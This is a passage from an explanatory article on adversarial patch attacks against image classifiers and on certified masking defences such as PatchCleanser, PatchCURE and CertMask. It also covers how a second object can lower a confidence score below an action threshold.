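The guarantee can often fail when the important detail is small, as it is on traffic signs. Saxena and colleagues found that it held for only 4.8% of sign pictures with their normally trained ResNet-50, and for 1.7% with a smaller network. The smaller network's error rate was about 3% when a mask was at the edge of the picture, but 50% to 59% when it was over the centre. The guarantee held for none of the 651 speed-limit signs, since signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same without their digits.

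Against real patches, the ResNet-50 was even slightly less accurate with the defence (74.6%) than without it (76.6%). The researchers therefore trained the network on pictures covered by pairs of the defence's own masks, often placed near the centre. The guarantee then held for 60.0% of pictures, and accuracy under attack rose to 85.7%. The defence lowered accuracy on unaltered signs from 96.1% to 93.7%.

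The improvement is large, but the researchers used only 2,000 pictures, trained each network once, and designed their patches to target the undefended network rather than the defence. It also isn't clear which cues the network uses when a mask covers the centre of a speed-limit sign. It may recognise the exposed edges of the digits, but it may also have learned accidental regularities in the photographs, which would make it less reliable on other roads.

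### Faster defences

Another type of defence limits how far a patch can interfere by giving each position in the grid a small window, as BagNet does. The greatest number of positions that a patch can affect along one side of the grid is

$$\left\lceil \frac{p+r-1}{s}\right\rceil$$

where $p$ is the width of the patch, $r$ is the width of the window and $s$ is the distance between neighbouring windows, all in pixels. The brackets mean that the result is rounded up. With a 32-pixel patch and 17-pixel windows placed 8 pixels apart, the answer is 6, so the patch affects at most 36 positions out of 676. The defence can then limit how much any position contributes.

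Such a network needs only one pass per picture, but its small windows miss larger patterns. PatchGuard, an early defence of this type, was only about 55% accurate on unaltered ImageNet pictures. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2023) combine the two approaches in *PatchCURE*. The first part of their network uses small windows and runs once, and only the second part runs repeatedly with different masks. They note that the strongest earlier defences often needed 10 to 100 times the computation of an undefended network. Their fastest versions run about as quickly as an undefended network, though their guarantee covers fewer pictures than PatchCleanser's.

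Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) use a single round of masking in *CertMask*, with several masks covering every possible patch position. The number of classifications therefore grows in proportion to the number of masks, whereas PatchCleanser may need to try every pair of masks. They report that their guarantee covers up to 13.4 percentage points more pictures than PatchCleanser's.

Other work extends the guarantee. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) adapts the two rounds of masks to multi-label classifiers, which suit crowded pictures better. *MRCert* (2026) claims to be the first masking defence that, once in use, can certify its answer for a picture that already has a patch on it. These defences don't make a classifier more certain about a guitar beside a dog, and their guarantees don't cover misleading text larger than the expected patch.

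### Systems that act above a threshold

Many automatic systems act only when a confidence score is high enough. A content filter may block a picture, a medical system may alert a doctor, and a car may warn its driver. For these systems, a fall in confidence can be as harmful as a wrong label because it can stop them from acting.

Suppose a filter blocks any picture in which the softmax probability for "rifle" is at least 0.8. If the rifle's logit is 10 and the other 999 classes are at 0, the probability is 0.96 and the filter blocks the picture. Now add a guitar with a logit of 9:

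$$p_{\text{rifle}} = \frac{e^{10}}{e^{10}+e^{9}+998} = \frac{22{,}026}{22{,}026+8{,}103+998} \approx 0.71$$

The filter lets the picture through. The rifle's logit hasn't changed and "rifle" still ranks first, so a test of top-1 accuracy would count the answer as correct. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 would catch this picture, but it would also block more harmless ones. A guitar with a slightly higher logit would still bring the rifle's score below 0.7.

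A filter can avoid this competition by using a separate yes-or-no score for each class, but dilution can still lower the score. Suppose the evidence for a rifle is 6 at the positions the rifle covers and −4 everywhere else. If the rifle covers 70% of the picture, its logit is 3 and its score is 0.95. If the photographer steps back to include the guitar, so that the rifle covers only half the picture, the logit falls to 1 and the score to 0.73. Checking several crops might catch the rifle, but each extra crop adds another chance of a false alarm.

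These numbers are invented, and there is much less evidence about how often such misses happen in practice. The closest documented case here is the elephant experiment by Rosenfeld and colleagues, in which the detector stopped reporting a cup and a book. Detectors usually report only boxes that score above a threshold, so the elephant may have pushed the scores for the cup and the book below it. The way the detector selects boxes could also explain the misses.

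The robot studies count completed tasks, and the patch studies count correct labels. Neither measures the rate of missed alerts for content filters, hospitals or cars. To measure that rate, researchers would have to record the score for the dangerous object with and without a second object, and compare both scores with the system's real threshold.

Masking defences don't fill this gap, because PatchCleanser guarantees the label but not the confidence. Having a system refuse to answer whenever something looks suspicious doesn't help either, because an attacker can force it to keep refusing, as Xiang and colleagues point out. In some settings a person can take over, but a driverless car has nobody to hand the decision to.
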